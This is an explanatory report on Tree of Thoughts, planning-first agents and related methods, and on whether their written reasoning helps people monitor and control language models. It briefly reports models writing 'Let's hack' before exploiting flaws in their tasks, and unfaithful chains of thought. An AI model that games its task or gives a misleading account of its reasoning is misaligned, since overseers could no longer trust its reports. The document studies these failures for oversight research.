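# Tree of Thoughts, planning first and multi-agent debate: whether structured reasoning makes language models easier to inspect and control

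## The three methods, and what transparency and control mean

A large language model is a program that continues text. Structured reasoning methods make such a model work through a problem in a set form before it answers. In Tree of Thoughts, the model searches a tree of possible steps; in planning first, it writes a plan and then follows it; in multi-agent debate, it exchanges drafts with copies of itself. Papers on all three methods came out in May 2023, and their main aim was to get more answers right. The methods also leave a written record, which some researchers hope people can use to see what a model is doing and to stop it when it goes wrong. How well the record serves these purposes depends on how the model produces it and on what "see" and "stop" mean.

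### How a model writes

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one and adds it to the end, and the model runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the tokens before it. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) stresses that these are small decisions made one after another, from left to right. The model can add a correction later in the text, but it cannot change a word that is already there.

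A *chain of thought* is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. The standard method comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). The prompt includes a few worked examples, and the model imitates their form. If the question is how many cars are in a parking lot that held 3 before 2 more arrived, the model writes that there were 3, that 2 more came and that 3 + 2 = 5, and then gives the answer. Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey*, report that just adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt improves results considerably.

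The extra text is part of how the model computes its answer. Nearly all leading models use a network design called the Transformer, in which information passes through a stack of layers in one direction. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down and reads it again, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to go through the text. This is probably the best reason to think an observer could learn something from reading the text, but it applies only to problems too hard for the layers alone. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that recent models can do more without writing anything down, which casts doubt on how long the argument will hold.

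Developers train a *reasoning model*, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. In its simplest form, this training rewards a correct final answer and does not score the chain. Korbak and colleagues see this as an opportunity for oversight. When an ordinary model is prompted to write a chain, the chain is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. A reasoning model's chain is under less of that pressure, so it may contain things that training has removed from its answers, such as an intention to cheat.

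A single chain can make a mistake early. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed a simple remedy called self-consistency, or *majority vote*. The method samples many chains for the same question and returns the most common final answer. The software picks tokens partly at random, so the chains differ. If 23 of 40 chains end in 18 and the rest end in various other numbers, the method returns 18. With 40 chains per question, Google's PaLM model solved 74.4% of a set of grade-school maths problems, up from 56.5% with a single chain.

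The vote counts answers and ignores the reasoning that led to them. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each chain by the probability the model gave it, adjusted for length. This scored 74.1%, practically the same as the unweighted vote, because the model gave good and bad chains about the same probability. The method needs answers that can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. It could be used to estimate the price of a holiday but would hardly work for planning one, since no two itineraries would have the same wording.

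### One trip, three methods

Suppose someone asks for four days in Lisbon for two people, at no more than 900 euros.

In Tree of Thoughts, software asks the model for several possible first decisions, such as an early flight on Tuesday or a late one on Friday, and then asks it how promising each one looks. The software adds a hotel and then daily plans to the best ones, and it can return to an earlier choice when a plan goes over budget. A *thought* is a piece of text that the model can generate and judge separately.

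A model that plans first writes out the stages of a job and then works through them. For a trip, the stages might be to fix the dates, book the flights, find a room, and divide the remaining money between meals and museums. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced *plan-and-solve*, in which a single prompt has the model "devise a plan" and "carry out the plan" in the same text. In a *plan-then-execute* design, a separate stage carries out the finished plan with tools such as a booking site.

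In *multi-agent debate*, several copies of the model each draft an itinerary without seeing the others' drafts. Each copy then reads the other drafts and revises its own. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, mostly used three copies and two rounds, and found that the copies almost always converged on a common answer.

### Structure in code and structure on the page

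These methods get their structure from different places. A *scaffold* is ordinary software that runs around a model and controls which prompts it answers, in what order, and what happens to its outputs. *A name for the things that AI companies are building*, an online essay, describes it as a traditional program that maps a model's responses to new prompts. Without a scaffold, a model answers a single prompt and stops. It can write a request to search for flights, but other software has to run the search, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* explains. Some companies call that software a harness, but this report calls all of it a scaffold.

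Tree of Thoughts and multi-agent debate need a scaffold because they consist of many separate calls to the model. Plan-and-solve needs almost none, because one call produces both the plan and the solution, and a second extracts the final answer. In *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts*, Besta, Memedi and colleagues (2024) classify dozens of methods partly by this difference. They list plan-and-solve as a chain inside a single prompt, with no schedule of its own. Tree of Thoughts spans many prompts and follows an explicit schedule that the user sets beforehand.

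The difference matters because code can enforce a structure that text can only describe. With the 900-euro budget, a scaffold can add up the prices in every draft and reject any that exceeds the limit, however well the model argues for a more expensive hotel. If the prompt only asks the model to check the budget, the model may write "total 870 euros, within budget" without having added anything up. *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, suggests enforced checks between steps. For example, the model writes an outline, a program tests whether it meets certain criteria, and the model writes the document only after the outline passes.

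Code can enforce the number and order of model calls and which copy of the model reads which text, but not what the text means. In Tree of Thoughts, the model generates the scores that decide which branches survive, and the code follows those scores whether they are good or bad.

The structure can also be in the text the model writes instead of in code. Plaat and colleagues describe work in which researchers trained a model on written-out searches, including dead ends, so that it learned to search without an outside program controlling the process. The resulting text can look much like the log of a tree search, but no program runs between branches that could cut one off.

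### Transparency

An overseer first needs access to the reasoning, and there are different levels of access. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish the raw chain of thought from a provider's summary of it and from the explanation shown to the user. Each step away from the raw text can lose something, such as the hesitation and backtracking that would have helped a reader judge how sure to be. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes two raters' assessments of whether chain monitoring was ready for use. One pointed out that three of four vendors already exposed some form of reasoning. The other hesitated because being able to see a chain doesn't mean it can be trusted.

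Trust in structured reasoning involves three properties. *Readability* is whether a person can follow the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) has graders score legibility by asking whether a typical person, without tools, could follow the reasoning in the language of the original question. The graders must ignore the quality of the reasoning. They score completeness separately, so a chain of thought in a different language from the question can get zero for legibility and full marks for containing every step.

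*Faithfulness* is whether the stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Reasoning can be easy to read without being faithful. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers examined the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the result and another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That explanation is clear and arithmetically sound, but it doesn't describe how the model did the sum.

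That account was given after the answer, and a chain written beforehand could be, and sometimes is, more reliable. Anthropic found the stated intermediate step inside the model when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, but found no trace of the calculation Claude claimed to have run for the cosine of a large number. The method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so a missing trace suggests, but does not prove, that the calculation never happened. It also took hours of human effort for prompts of a few dozen words. Researchers therefore usually infer faithfulness from behaviour. For example, *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests whether a chain helps an observer predict the model's answer to a slightly altered question.

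*Monitorability* is whether an observer who reads the reasoning can detect a given kind of error or misconduct, so it depends on both the observer and the misconduct. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes one way to test it, which is to change something in the model's input, see whether its behaviour changes, and then see whether a monitor can tell this from the reasoning. The reasoning can pass such a test while leaving out most of what happened inside the model. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their task, and a monitor needs little more than such a statement to detect the misconduct.

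The opposite failure also occurs, when the monitor has all the relevant text and misjudges it. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three language models some program code, another model's analysis of its security flaws, and the reference answer. For one of the models tested, the jury's verdict (correct, partly correct or incorrect) matched that of human reviewers in 42% of cases. Answering "correct" every time would have matched in 53%. In one case the jury unanimously accepted a claimed overflow that could not happen, because the functions involved all stop reading at the same character. A human expert with the same material rejected the claim.

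### Control

*Control* is the ability of a person or program to change, limit or stop what a system does. One kind is steering the system before it gives an answer. For example, the traveller can strike the expensive hotel off the plan or pick the Tuesday branch of the tree. Besta and colleagues note that a tree search can rate its branches with human scores instead of the model's own. This kind of steering works only if the later text actually follows from the earlier text. If the model was going to book the expensive hotel anyway, striking it off the plan has no effect.

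An overseer can also approve or stop actions as they come up. For example, an agent that has chosen a flight can wait for approval before it pays. Anthropic recommends letting agents pause for human feedback at checkpoints and giving them stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of steps. Approval does not require faithful reasoning, since the overseer can judge the flight itself, but the overseer does have to check the flight before approving it.

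Control can also come from limits that the model cannot override. If an agent pays with a card that holds 900 euros, it cannot spend 1,000, whatever its plan contains and whether or not anyone reads it. The limit holds as long as the model cannot change the card or the code behind it. But it restricts only the amount spent, so the agent can still book the wrong flight if it costs no more than 900 euros. A system can therefore have either transparency or control without the other.

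### Three views and four questions

Opinions differ on how much transparency and control structured reasoning provides. The *readability view* is that breaking reasoning into written steps lets people follow it and steer it. The *performance view* is that structure is a way to get better answers, and that the written steps don't necessarily show what produced those answers. The *enforcement view* is that structure gives control only when software outside the model makes the model follow it.

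The readability view is as old as the methods. Yao and colleagues wrote that their trees make decisions easier to interpret because the trees consist of "readable, high-level language reasoning instead of implicit, low-level token values". A year earlier, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* had called the chain "an interpretable window" into the model's behaviour. It added that a full account of the underlying computation remained an open question, which is roughly where the performance view starts.

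The views differ on four questions that evidence can help answer. The first is whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it shows. If changing the steps leaves the answer unchanged, the readability view is wrong that people can steer the model through those steps. The second is whether agents carry out the plans they state. If they don't, approving a plan gives a person very little control unless code keeps the agent to it. The third is whether people can catch errors with plans and trees. Even a perfectly faithful tree may have too many branches for a tired reader to check. The fourth is whether debate helps a judge who knows less than the debaters. This question concerns *judged debate*, in which two debaters argue for opposing answers and the judge has to choose. On the readability view, the exchange should expose the error, while on the performance view the better arguer may win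 with the wrong answer.

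## Tree of Thoughts and the claim that a written search tree can be inspected

Tree of Thoughts is a good first test of the readability view because its record includes the options the model rejected as well as those it followed. Yao and colleagues took the idea from Newell, Shaw and Simon, who from the 1950s onwards described problem solving as a search through a tree of partial solutions. People don't try every branch, but use rough rules, or heuristics, to guess which ones are worth following. In earlier search programs, either programmers wrote the heuristic by hand, as for the chess computer Deep Blue, or the system learned it from data, as AlphaGo did for Go. In Tree of Thoughts, the language model makes the guess itself, in words.

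### How the search works

Each node of the tree is a *state*, which consists of the problem x and the thoughts so far, z₁ to zᵢ. Yao and colleagues write it as s = [x, z₁…zᵢ]. Adding another thought to a state makes a new node below it. The designer decides how big a thought should be. Yao and colleagues used one line of arithmetic in a number puzzle, one word in a crossword and a short plan in a writing task. A thought should be big enough for the model to judge whether it helps, which a single token usually isn't. It should also be small enough for the model to come up with several good ones, and a whole book is usually too long to be coherent.

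The model does two jobs in the search. As the *thought generator*, G(p, s, k), the model p takes a state s and produces k possible next thoughts. It can *sample* them in separate calls with the same prompt, which suits long thoughts such as plans because independent attempts tend to differ. It can also *propose* them as a list in a single call, which suits short thoughts because the earlier ones are in the model's context and it can avoid repeating them.

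The model acts as the *state evaluator*, V(p, S), by estimating how promising the states in a set S are. It can *value* each state separately, with a number from 1 to 10 or a label such as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", or it can *vote* by comparing the states and picking the best. Voting suits qualities that are hard to score in isolation, such as the coherence of a passage. The software can repeat either kind of call several times and combine the results.

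An ordinary search algorithm decides what to do with the thoughts and their values. Breadth-first search goes through the tree one level at a time:

1. Start with a set that contains only the problem.
2. For each state in the set, generate k next thoughts, and add each thought to its state to make a new candidate.
3. Evaluate all the candidates.
4. Keep the b candidates with the highest values and drop the rest.
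5. Repeat from step 2 until the tree is T levels deep, then have the model write an answer from the best remaining state.

Depth-first search tries the most promising thought first and evaluates the new state. If the value is above a set threshold, it goes deeper. If not, it prunes the branch, leaving everything below that state unexplored, and goes back to the parent state to try the next thought. A single "impossible" label can therefore rule out a branch permanently, whereas breadth-first search can keep a state with that label if there are too few better ones to fill the b places.

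### A worked example

In the Game of 24, the player gets four numbers and has to make 24 with basic arithmetic, using each number once. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24. A thought is one operation on two of the remaining numbers, so the tree has three levels. Yao and colleagues kept up to five candidates at each level, but a breadth of two is enough to show how the search works.

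| Level | Thought | Numbers left | Evaluator's verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure: (10 − 4) × 4 = 24 | kept |
| 1 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | sure: (13 − 9) × 6 = 24 | kept |
| 1 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | impossible | dropped |
| 2, after 13 − 9 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4, 6 | sure: 4 × 6 = 24 | kept |
| 2, after 13 − 9 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8, 10 | impossible | dropped |
| 2, after 10 − 4 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 6 | sure: 4 × 6 = 24 | kept |
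| 2, after 10 − 4 | 13 − 6 = 7 | 7, 9 | impossible | dropped |
| 3 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 | sure | answer |
| 3 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 10 | impossible | dropped |

The verdict on 10, 13, 13 comes from the illustration by Yao and colleagues, and the others are what an error-free evaluator would return. *interwhen* (2026), a paper on checking a model's reasoning while it writes, includes an evaluator prompt for this game with ten worked examples. One labels 4, 4, 10 as "sure", so a model given this prompt could copy the verdict for the first node in the table.

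In the illustration, the evaluator rejects 10, 13, 13 after trying two combinations, (13 − 10) × 13 = 39 and 10 + 13 + 13 = 36. It then writes that there is "no way to obtain 24 with these big numbers". This conclusion is correct, but two attempts don't establish it, because there are up to 108 ways to combine three numbers with the four operations. To check whether the search was right to drop this node, a reader has to do the remaining arithmetic.

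Both states kept at the second level have 4 and 6 left. They differ only in the order of the steps, but they are separate nodes in the tree, so one of the two places goes to a duplicate.

### Results and costs in 2023

Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard games in May 2023. It solved 4% of them with a chain of thought and 9% with a majority vote over 100 chains. Tree of Thoughts solved 45% with a breadth of one and 74% with a breadth of five. About 60% of the single chains had already failed after their first operation. A first step such as 4 + 9 may leave the puzzle with no solution, but the chain still continues from it.

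A search with a breadth of one keeps only one branch at each level, so it is hardly a tree. It still accounts for 41 points of the 70-point gap between the chain and the full search. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from listing several next steps and judging them before choosing one, and the rest from keeping several branches open.

The search used about as much computation as writing 100 chains. It generated around 5,500 tokens per game, against 6,700 for the chains, and cost $0.74 per game, against $0.47, at the prices of the time. At least one of the 100 chains was correct in 49% of games, and the tree solved far more. This is a realistic comparison for this game because a few lines of code can check whether an equation equals 24, although Yao and colleagues treat the 49% as an idealised result, since something has to pick out the correct chain.

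Tree of Thoughts brought only small gains on tasks that GPT-4 could already do. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the score rose from 86% with a chain of thought to 90% with a tree. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several facts, it rose from 82% to 83%. Each test used 100 questions, so the gains were four questions and one question. Yao and colleagues note that the difficulty in StrategyQA is mostly knowing the facts, which searching doesn't help with.

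The writing task was somewhere in between. The model was given four unrelated sentences and had to write four paragraphs, each ending in one of them. It sampled five plans and voted for one, then wrote five passages from that plan and voted again to choose a passage. Some of the paper's authors compared 100 pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced which. They judged the Tree of Thoughts passage more coherent in 41 pairs and the chain-of-thought passage more coherent in 21.

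### The case for reading the tree

Yao and colleagues claim that readable language makes the tree easier to interpret. They say this in a short passage on the method's wider effects, which also mentions a better opportunity for human alignment. They did not test the claim with readers, and the passage doesn't discuss how a person would use the tree. But there is a better case for the claim than the one they give.

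A single chain shows the step the model took but usually not the steps it could have taken. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) compares an ordinary chain of thought to a search that always takes the option ranked best by an "unknown, latent heuristic" inside the model. Tree of Thoughts makes the model write out part of that heuristic. For example, a chain that opens with 13 − 9 may never mention 4 + 9, while the tree shows that the model considered 4 + 9, how it judged that step and what reason it wrote down.

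The code also guarantees that the verdicts affect the search. The model may have written "impossible" for some reason other than the size of the numbers, but the search dropped the node because of that word, and anyone who knows the algorithm and the values can work out which nodes it kept. A chain of thought has no such guarantee, since a model can write that an idea won't work and then use it anyway. This is probably the strongest point in favour of the tree, and it comes more from the scaffold than from the readable language.

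The tree also gives a person clear places to intervene. A person could mark a node that looks promising as impossible, restore one that the search dropped, or correct a mistake in the list of remaining numbers. The software builds each new prompt from the text of the state, so the model receives only the corrected version. The model could still misread the correction, but the person can search again from that node without rerunning the rest of the tree.

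How much of the search a reader can inspect depends on what the developer saves. In *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025), a programming tutorial, each node stores its state, thought, value and list of children, but not the evaluator's reasons. A reader can therefore see that a node scored badly but not why. The tutorial notes that the method doesn't strictly require an explicit tree, although one makes the search easier to understand and draw.

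Sometimes the evaluator gives no reason for its judgment, so the tree has none to record. *Forest-of-Thought* (2024), which runs several such trees on the same problem, prints an exchange in which the evaluator's whole response to a state is the word "impossible". It also prints the eight first steps that the model proposed for the numbers 4, 5, 6 and 10, although the rules allow 36. The tree records the steps that the search rejected but not the 28 that the model never proposed, and a reader may not think of those either.

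A written reason can also be plainly wrong. *Boosting of Thoughts* (2024), whose method feeds comments on earlier attempts back to the model, includes an attempt to make 24 from 4, 5, 10 and 11 that ends in 5.5. The final step got a score of 0.9, higher than the two before it, with a comment that 5.5 "is mathematically equal to 24". Any reader will spot the mistake, which is a point in favour of readable records, but the software uses the score whether or not anybody reads the comment. A program that compares the result with 24 would catch the mistake every time.

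### When the evaluator prunes the right answer

The crossword experiment by Yao and colleagues is a harder test of the claim, because a reader can't check the evaluator's verdicts with arithmetic. The model had to fill a five-by-five grid from ten clues. Each thought was one word, and the search was depth-first with a limit of 100 steps. After each new word, the evaluator judged, for every clue still open, whether any word could fit the letters already in place. If it judged even one clue impossible, the software pruned the branch and backtracked.

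This search solved four of 20 puzzles and got 60% of the words right, compared with about 16% for a chain of thought. But the evaluator sometimes rejected correct states. Small crosswords contain many rare and obsolete words, and GPT-4 didn't recognise all of them. One was "agend", an old form of "agendum", which the model took for a misspelling of "agenda".

Yao and colleagues then turned the pruning off. The results got worse overall, with about 42% of the words right and only one puzzle solved. Yet the search reached the correct grid in four puzzles, three of which the search with pruning had failed to solve within its 100 steps. So pruning based on the verdicts helped on average but also cut off some correct answers.

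A record of the search shows where this kind of error happened, as a node with the right letters, a verdict of "impossible" and nothing below it. But to find the error, a reader has to look at that node and know that "agend" is a word. Each step can include a verdict on every open clue, so a long search can produce several hundred verdicts for a single small crossword, and the mistaken ones look no different from the correct ones. A reader who is no better than the model at recognizing old English words will probably agree that "agend" is a typo.

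The experiment also gives a rough idea of what a good reader could add. The software returned the deepest grid it had reached, or the first one if several were equally deep, but in some puzzles a better grid was elsewhere in the tree. When Yao and colleagues used the correct solutions to pick the best state from each search, the number of solved puzzles rose from four to seven, so the tree already contained the right answer to three puzzles the software had failed to solve. A person wouldn't have the solutions, but someone good at crosswords can often tell whether a full grid fits its clues.

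### Graphs, statistics and agents

Later methods changed the shape of the tree and the way the software chooses a branch. *Graph of Thoughts* (Besta, Blach and colleagues, 2023) lets thoughts merge as well as split. To sort a long list of numbers, for example, the model can split it into pieces, sort each piece and combine the results. The paper reports 62% better sorting than with Tree of Thoughts, at a cost more than 31% lower. The graph is harder to audit in one respect, because a merged thought has several parents and an error in it could have come from any of them or from the merging. In a tree, every node has a single path back to the problem, so a reader can follow an error to its source.

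Other researchers use Monte Carlo tree search, a method that became known through game-playing programs. It builds the tree over many rounds. In each round the software selects a path down the tree, adds a new node, estimates how good that node is, often by continuing to a full solution, and updates the statistics of every node on the path. In the standard version, it selects the child with the highest value of

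q + c √(ln N / n)

where q is the child's average result so far, n is how often the search has visited it, N is how often the search has visited its parent, and c is a constant. The first term favours branches that have done well, and the second favours branches that the search has rarely tried.

This weakens the claim that every choice comes with a stated reason. The immediate reason for following a branch is now an average over earlier rounds plus a bonus for novelty. A reader can check the sum, but there may be no sentence that explains why the branch is good. Readers also have more to read. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), lists 16 to 128 rounds and a depth of 8 to 20 steps as typical settings for maths and logic problems.

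The survey also suggests that the crossword result applies to other tasks. According to Wei and colleagues, search works best when the final answer can be checked reliably, for example with the tests that come with a programming task. Gains of 10–40% over a single attempt are common on such tasks, but gains on open-ended writing are usually marginal. When the evaluator's scores are only weakly related to correctness, a longer search can lower accuracy because it has more chances to find states that the evaluator overrates. A simpler method, such as a small majority vote, is often better in such cases.

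Work on the original method continues. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) adapts it to a limited number of model calls. In *TSLM*, Kim, Doo and Seo (2026) train a model to write the branches of a search within a single output. But the most prominent applications in 2025 and 2026 have been in research and programming, where the software can run what the model produces.

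In *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), a system that automates research projects, each node in the search tree is a version of the code for an experiment, and the best-performing versions go on to the next stage. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar search in Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), where a language model rewrites a scientific program while a tree search steers it towards a higher score on a chosen quality measure. Google Research (2026) reports that its scientists have used ERA in epidemiology, cosmology, atmospheric monitoring and neuroscience.

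The tree in Google Research's *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* is easier to trust than a crossword tree in one way, because each score comes from running a program. Anyone with the program and the data can run it again, so a reader doesn't have to rely on the model's opinion of its own work. But *ERA* mentions thousands of options, far too many to read in full. A score also shows only how well a program did on the chosen measure, so somebody still has to read the code to judge whether its method makes scientific sense.

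In all these systems, a fixed rule decides which branch comes next. *TreeFlex*, a system from Meta (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), leaves that choice to the model. It starts from the *ReAct loop*, a common agent design in which a model reasons, takes one action, reads the result and repeats. In that loop, all the steps, including failed attempts, accumulate in one long text. TreeFlex instead saves intermediate states as nodes, each with a short summary written by the model. In one role, the model reads all the summaries, picks a node and writes an instruction to carry out there. In the other, it carries out the instruction with tools and sees only the path that led to that node. The software saves and restores the states but doesn't score them.

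On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, a small trained model resolved 54.9% of the tasks with TreeFlex and 43.3% with an earlier system that handles subtasks in temporary branches and keeps only a report of each. TreeFlex took 29 minutes per attempt, compared with about six for the earlier system. On questions that required searching through documents, TreeFlex scored 48.8% and a plain ReAct loop scored 41.5%, but TreeFlex generated about seven times as many tokens. The extra computation doesn't explain all of this gain, since a majority vote over five ReAct attempts used nearly as many document searches and reads and scored 44%.

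It is less clear that the branching itself made the difference. In the document task, Li and colleagues trained seven variants that branched to very different degrees, and all scored within five points of one another. In the software task, training raised the success rate from 51.1% to 54.9%, while the share of attempts that went back to an earlier node fell from 43% to 12%. Each variant had only one training run, so these patterns could be partly due to chance, but they fit the idea that TreeFlex helps at least partly by keeping irrelevant text out of the model's context.

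TreeFlex gives an overseer one advantage over the trees of 2023. A node in the software task includes a snapshot of the code, so going back to it also undoes the changes the agent later made to its working copy. A person could use the same snapshots to resume from just before a mistake. The summaries are less useful for finding the mistake, however. Li and colleagues restored the full text of a path in the software task because error messages and code changes are "hard to summarize faithfully", and a person who reads only the summaries has the same problem. The reader also cannot work out the search's choices from scores, because TreeFlex has none and the choice of node depends once again on a heuristic inside the model. Yao and colleagues' algorithm keeps the states with the highest values, so anyone can check that it did.

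## Planning before acting, and the claim that a plan can be checked and changed

Unlike a search tree, which shows what a model considered while it was working, a plan is written before the model starts, so a person can read it and change it while changes are still easy to make. That is now one of the main arguments for planning first, but "Plan-and-Solve Prompting" introduced its method mainly to stop models from skipping steps in school maths problems.

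### Two sentences in a prompt

In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang and colleagues started from the mistakes GPT-3 made when they prompted it with "Let's think step by step". GPT-3 got 46 of 100 GSM8K problems wrong. It misunderstood the problem in 27 cases, left out a necessary step in 12 and miscalculated in 7.

Wang and colleagues replaced that sentence with two others in a prompt they called PS: "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem" and "Then, let's carry out the plan and solve the problem step by step". A fuller version, PS+, adds instructions to list the relevant variables with their numbers, work out intermediate results, and pay attention to calculation and common sense. They expected the list of variables to reduce missing steps, since a model that overlooks a number will probably also skip the step that uses it.

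| Prompt | Average on six arithmetic datasets | GSM8K | Misunderstandings | Missing steps | Miscalculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 70.4% | 56.4% | 27 | 12 | 7 |
| PS | 72.9% | 58.2% | 26 | 10 | 7 |
| PS+ | 76.7% | 59.3% | 27 | 7 | 5 |

On the same 100 GSM8K problems, missing steps became less common, as intended, but misunderstandings hardly changed and were still the most frequent mistake. People who read plans to catch errors can miss these misunderstandings, because a plan for the wrong problem can still be complete and clearly laid out.

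The gains also depended on the exact wording of the prompt. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, three versions of PS+ scored 42.9%, 43.7% and 46.0%, and the main results use the highest. That 3.1-point spread is slightly larger than the average gain from switching from "Let's think step by step" to PS, so the published figures probably overstate the method's benefit a little.

A majority vote helped far more than a plan did. Voting over ten samples raised the GSM8K score of a PS+ prompt by 15 points, from 58.7% to 73.7%. With the same vote, "Let's think step by step" reached 70.7%, so the plan added three points. GPT-3 is long out of date, so these results are mostly of historical interest, but they fit the performance view.

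### From a prompt to an agent

With plan-and-solve, the model starts on the solution before anyone can read the plan. To give a person time to read it, the software has to stop the model after the plan and have it write the solution in a separate step. The model doesn't always write a plan, either; Wang and colleagues found plans in 90 of the 100 outputs they checked.

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, described a design of this kind in the same month in a post titled *Plan-and-Execute Agents* (2023). One call to a model, the planner, produces a list of steps. Ordinary code splits the list and passes the steps one by one to an executor, which chooses and uses tools. The first version did not revise the plan once it was made. LangChain called many of the expected improvements "largely theoretical" because it had not yet tested them on benchmarks.

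*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes plan-then-execute as a family of designs. The plan can be a numbered list or a graph that shows which steps depend on which. The executor can be a small model, a complete agent, or a few lines of code that call fixed functions. Some systems add a verifier, either a person or a program, that inspects the plan before the executor starts. If the verifier is a model, Del Rosario and colleagues recommend that its prompt or underlying model differ from the planner's, so that it is less likely to repeat the planner's mistakes.

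The main alternative is the ReAct loop, which has no separate planning stage. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, introduced it a few months before the same first author's work on Tree of Thoughts. An ordinary agent chooses each action from a set A, such as the buttons on a web page. ReAct enlarges the set to A ∪ L, where L is everything the model could write. A choice from L is a thought. It has no effect on the outside world, and the software just adds it to the context:

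cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, thought)

Here cₜ is everything the agent has seen and done up to step t. A thought can therefore affect later actions only because the model rereads it, so a person might be able to steer the agent by editing the thought. Yao and colleagues tried this in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. In one game that the agent had failed, a person deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another, and the agent then finished the task. Yao and colleagues called the method "controllable" partly because of this result, but one example isn't enough to tell how often such edits work.

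Thoughts seemed to improve performance. In ALFWorld, the agent solved 45% of the games with the best prompt without thoughts, and between 48% and 71% with the six ReAct prompts. But *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the performance to close similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the task, and finds that neither the mixing of thoughts with actions nor the specific content of the thoughts accounts for it. If that is right, an overseer may learn less from the thoughts about why the agent acts as it does than Yao and colleagues hoped.

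### Booking a flight both ways

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested agents on everyday tasks, including booking a flight. In that task, the user has an important meeting next Wednesday and wants to fly from London to Amsterdam tomorrow morning and back tomorrow night. Users can add, delete, edit or split the steps of the agent's plan. The agent then turns each main step into a single action, which the user can approve, replace by hand or ask the agent to change.

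The table below compares a design like this with a ReAct loop on the same task, assuming that the software pauses at the same points in both.

| Point in the task | Plan-then-execute | ReAct loop |
|---|---|---|
| Before any action | The person sees all the steps: find a morning flight, book it, find an evening return, book it. They can change any of them. | The person sees the request and perhaps a first thought, such as "I need to find morning flights". They can reword either. |
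| After the first search | The person sees the flights and the remaining steps. They can pick a flight or change what comes next. | The person sees the flights and a new thought about them. They can edit the thought before the agent acts on it. |
| Before the first payment | The person sees the proposed booking and the step it belongs to. They can approve, correct or replace it. | The person sees the proposed booking and the thought before it. They can approve, correct or replace it. |
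| After the first booking | The person sees that the return flight is still to come, and can change or drop it. | The person sees what the agent has done so far. They may not know whether it will look for a return until the next thought. |

Both designs can stop the agent from paying for the wrong flight, but the plan is more useful for problems involving several steps. In this example, the agent books the outbound flight before checking that there is a return. Someone reading the plan can move the search for a return flight ahead of the first payment, while someone following the loop may not discover the problem until the agent has bought a nonrefundable ticket. The plan also shows both dates together, so a reader might notice that flying tomorrow makes sense only if tomorrow is the Wednesday of the meeting.

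A plan can't include what the agent doesn't know yet. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to follow the top contributor to a software project. Before the agent opens the website, its plan can only tell it to find out who that is and follow them. Similarly, a traveller who approves "book a morning flight" has approved a description that might fit a dozen flights with different prices and airports.

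### When the plan no longer fits

If the morning flights are sold out, what happens next depends on the kind of plan. Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026), in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, distinguish static plans, which the model writes once, from dynamic plans, which it revises either when the executor runs into a problem or at every step.

A fixed plan leaves the executor with an instruction it can't carry out. The executor may stop, or it may carry on and book a return from a city the traveller will never reach. Erdogan and colleagues warn that an executor can "blindly follow the steps" in such cases. The advantage of a fixed plan is that the person knows what they approved. Del Rosario and colleagues consider this rigidity useful for predictability and security, but a defect when the original plan is flawed and the agent cannot replan.

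Replanning after each step lets the agent use what it has just learned. Erdogan and colleagues tested this on 165 web tasks, such as posting comments and looking up orders. Their best system with a fixed plan completed 43.6% of them, and the version that replanned after every action completed 53.9%. Some of the gain may come from extra training examples that showed the second planner how to revise plans. The researchers report that replanning this often can be slow and inefficient.

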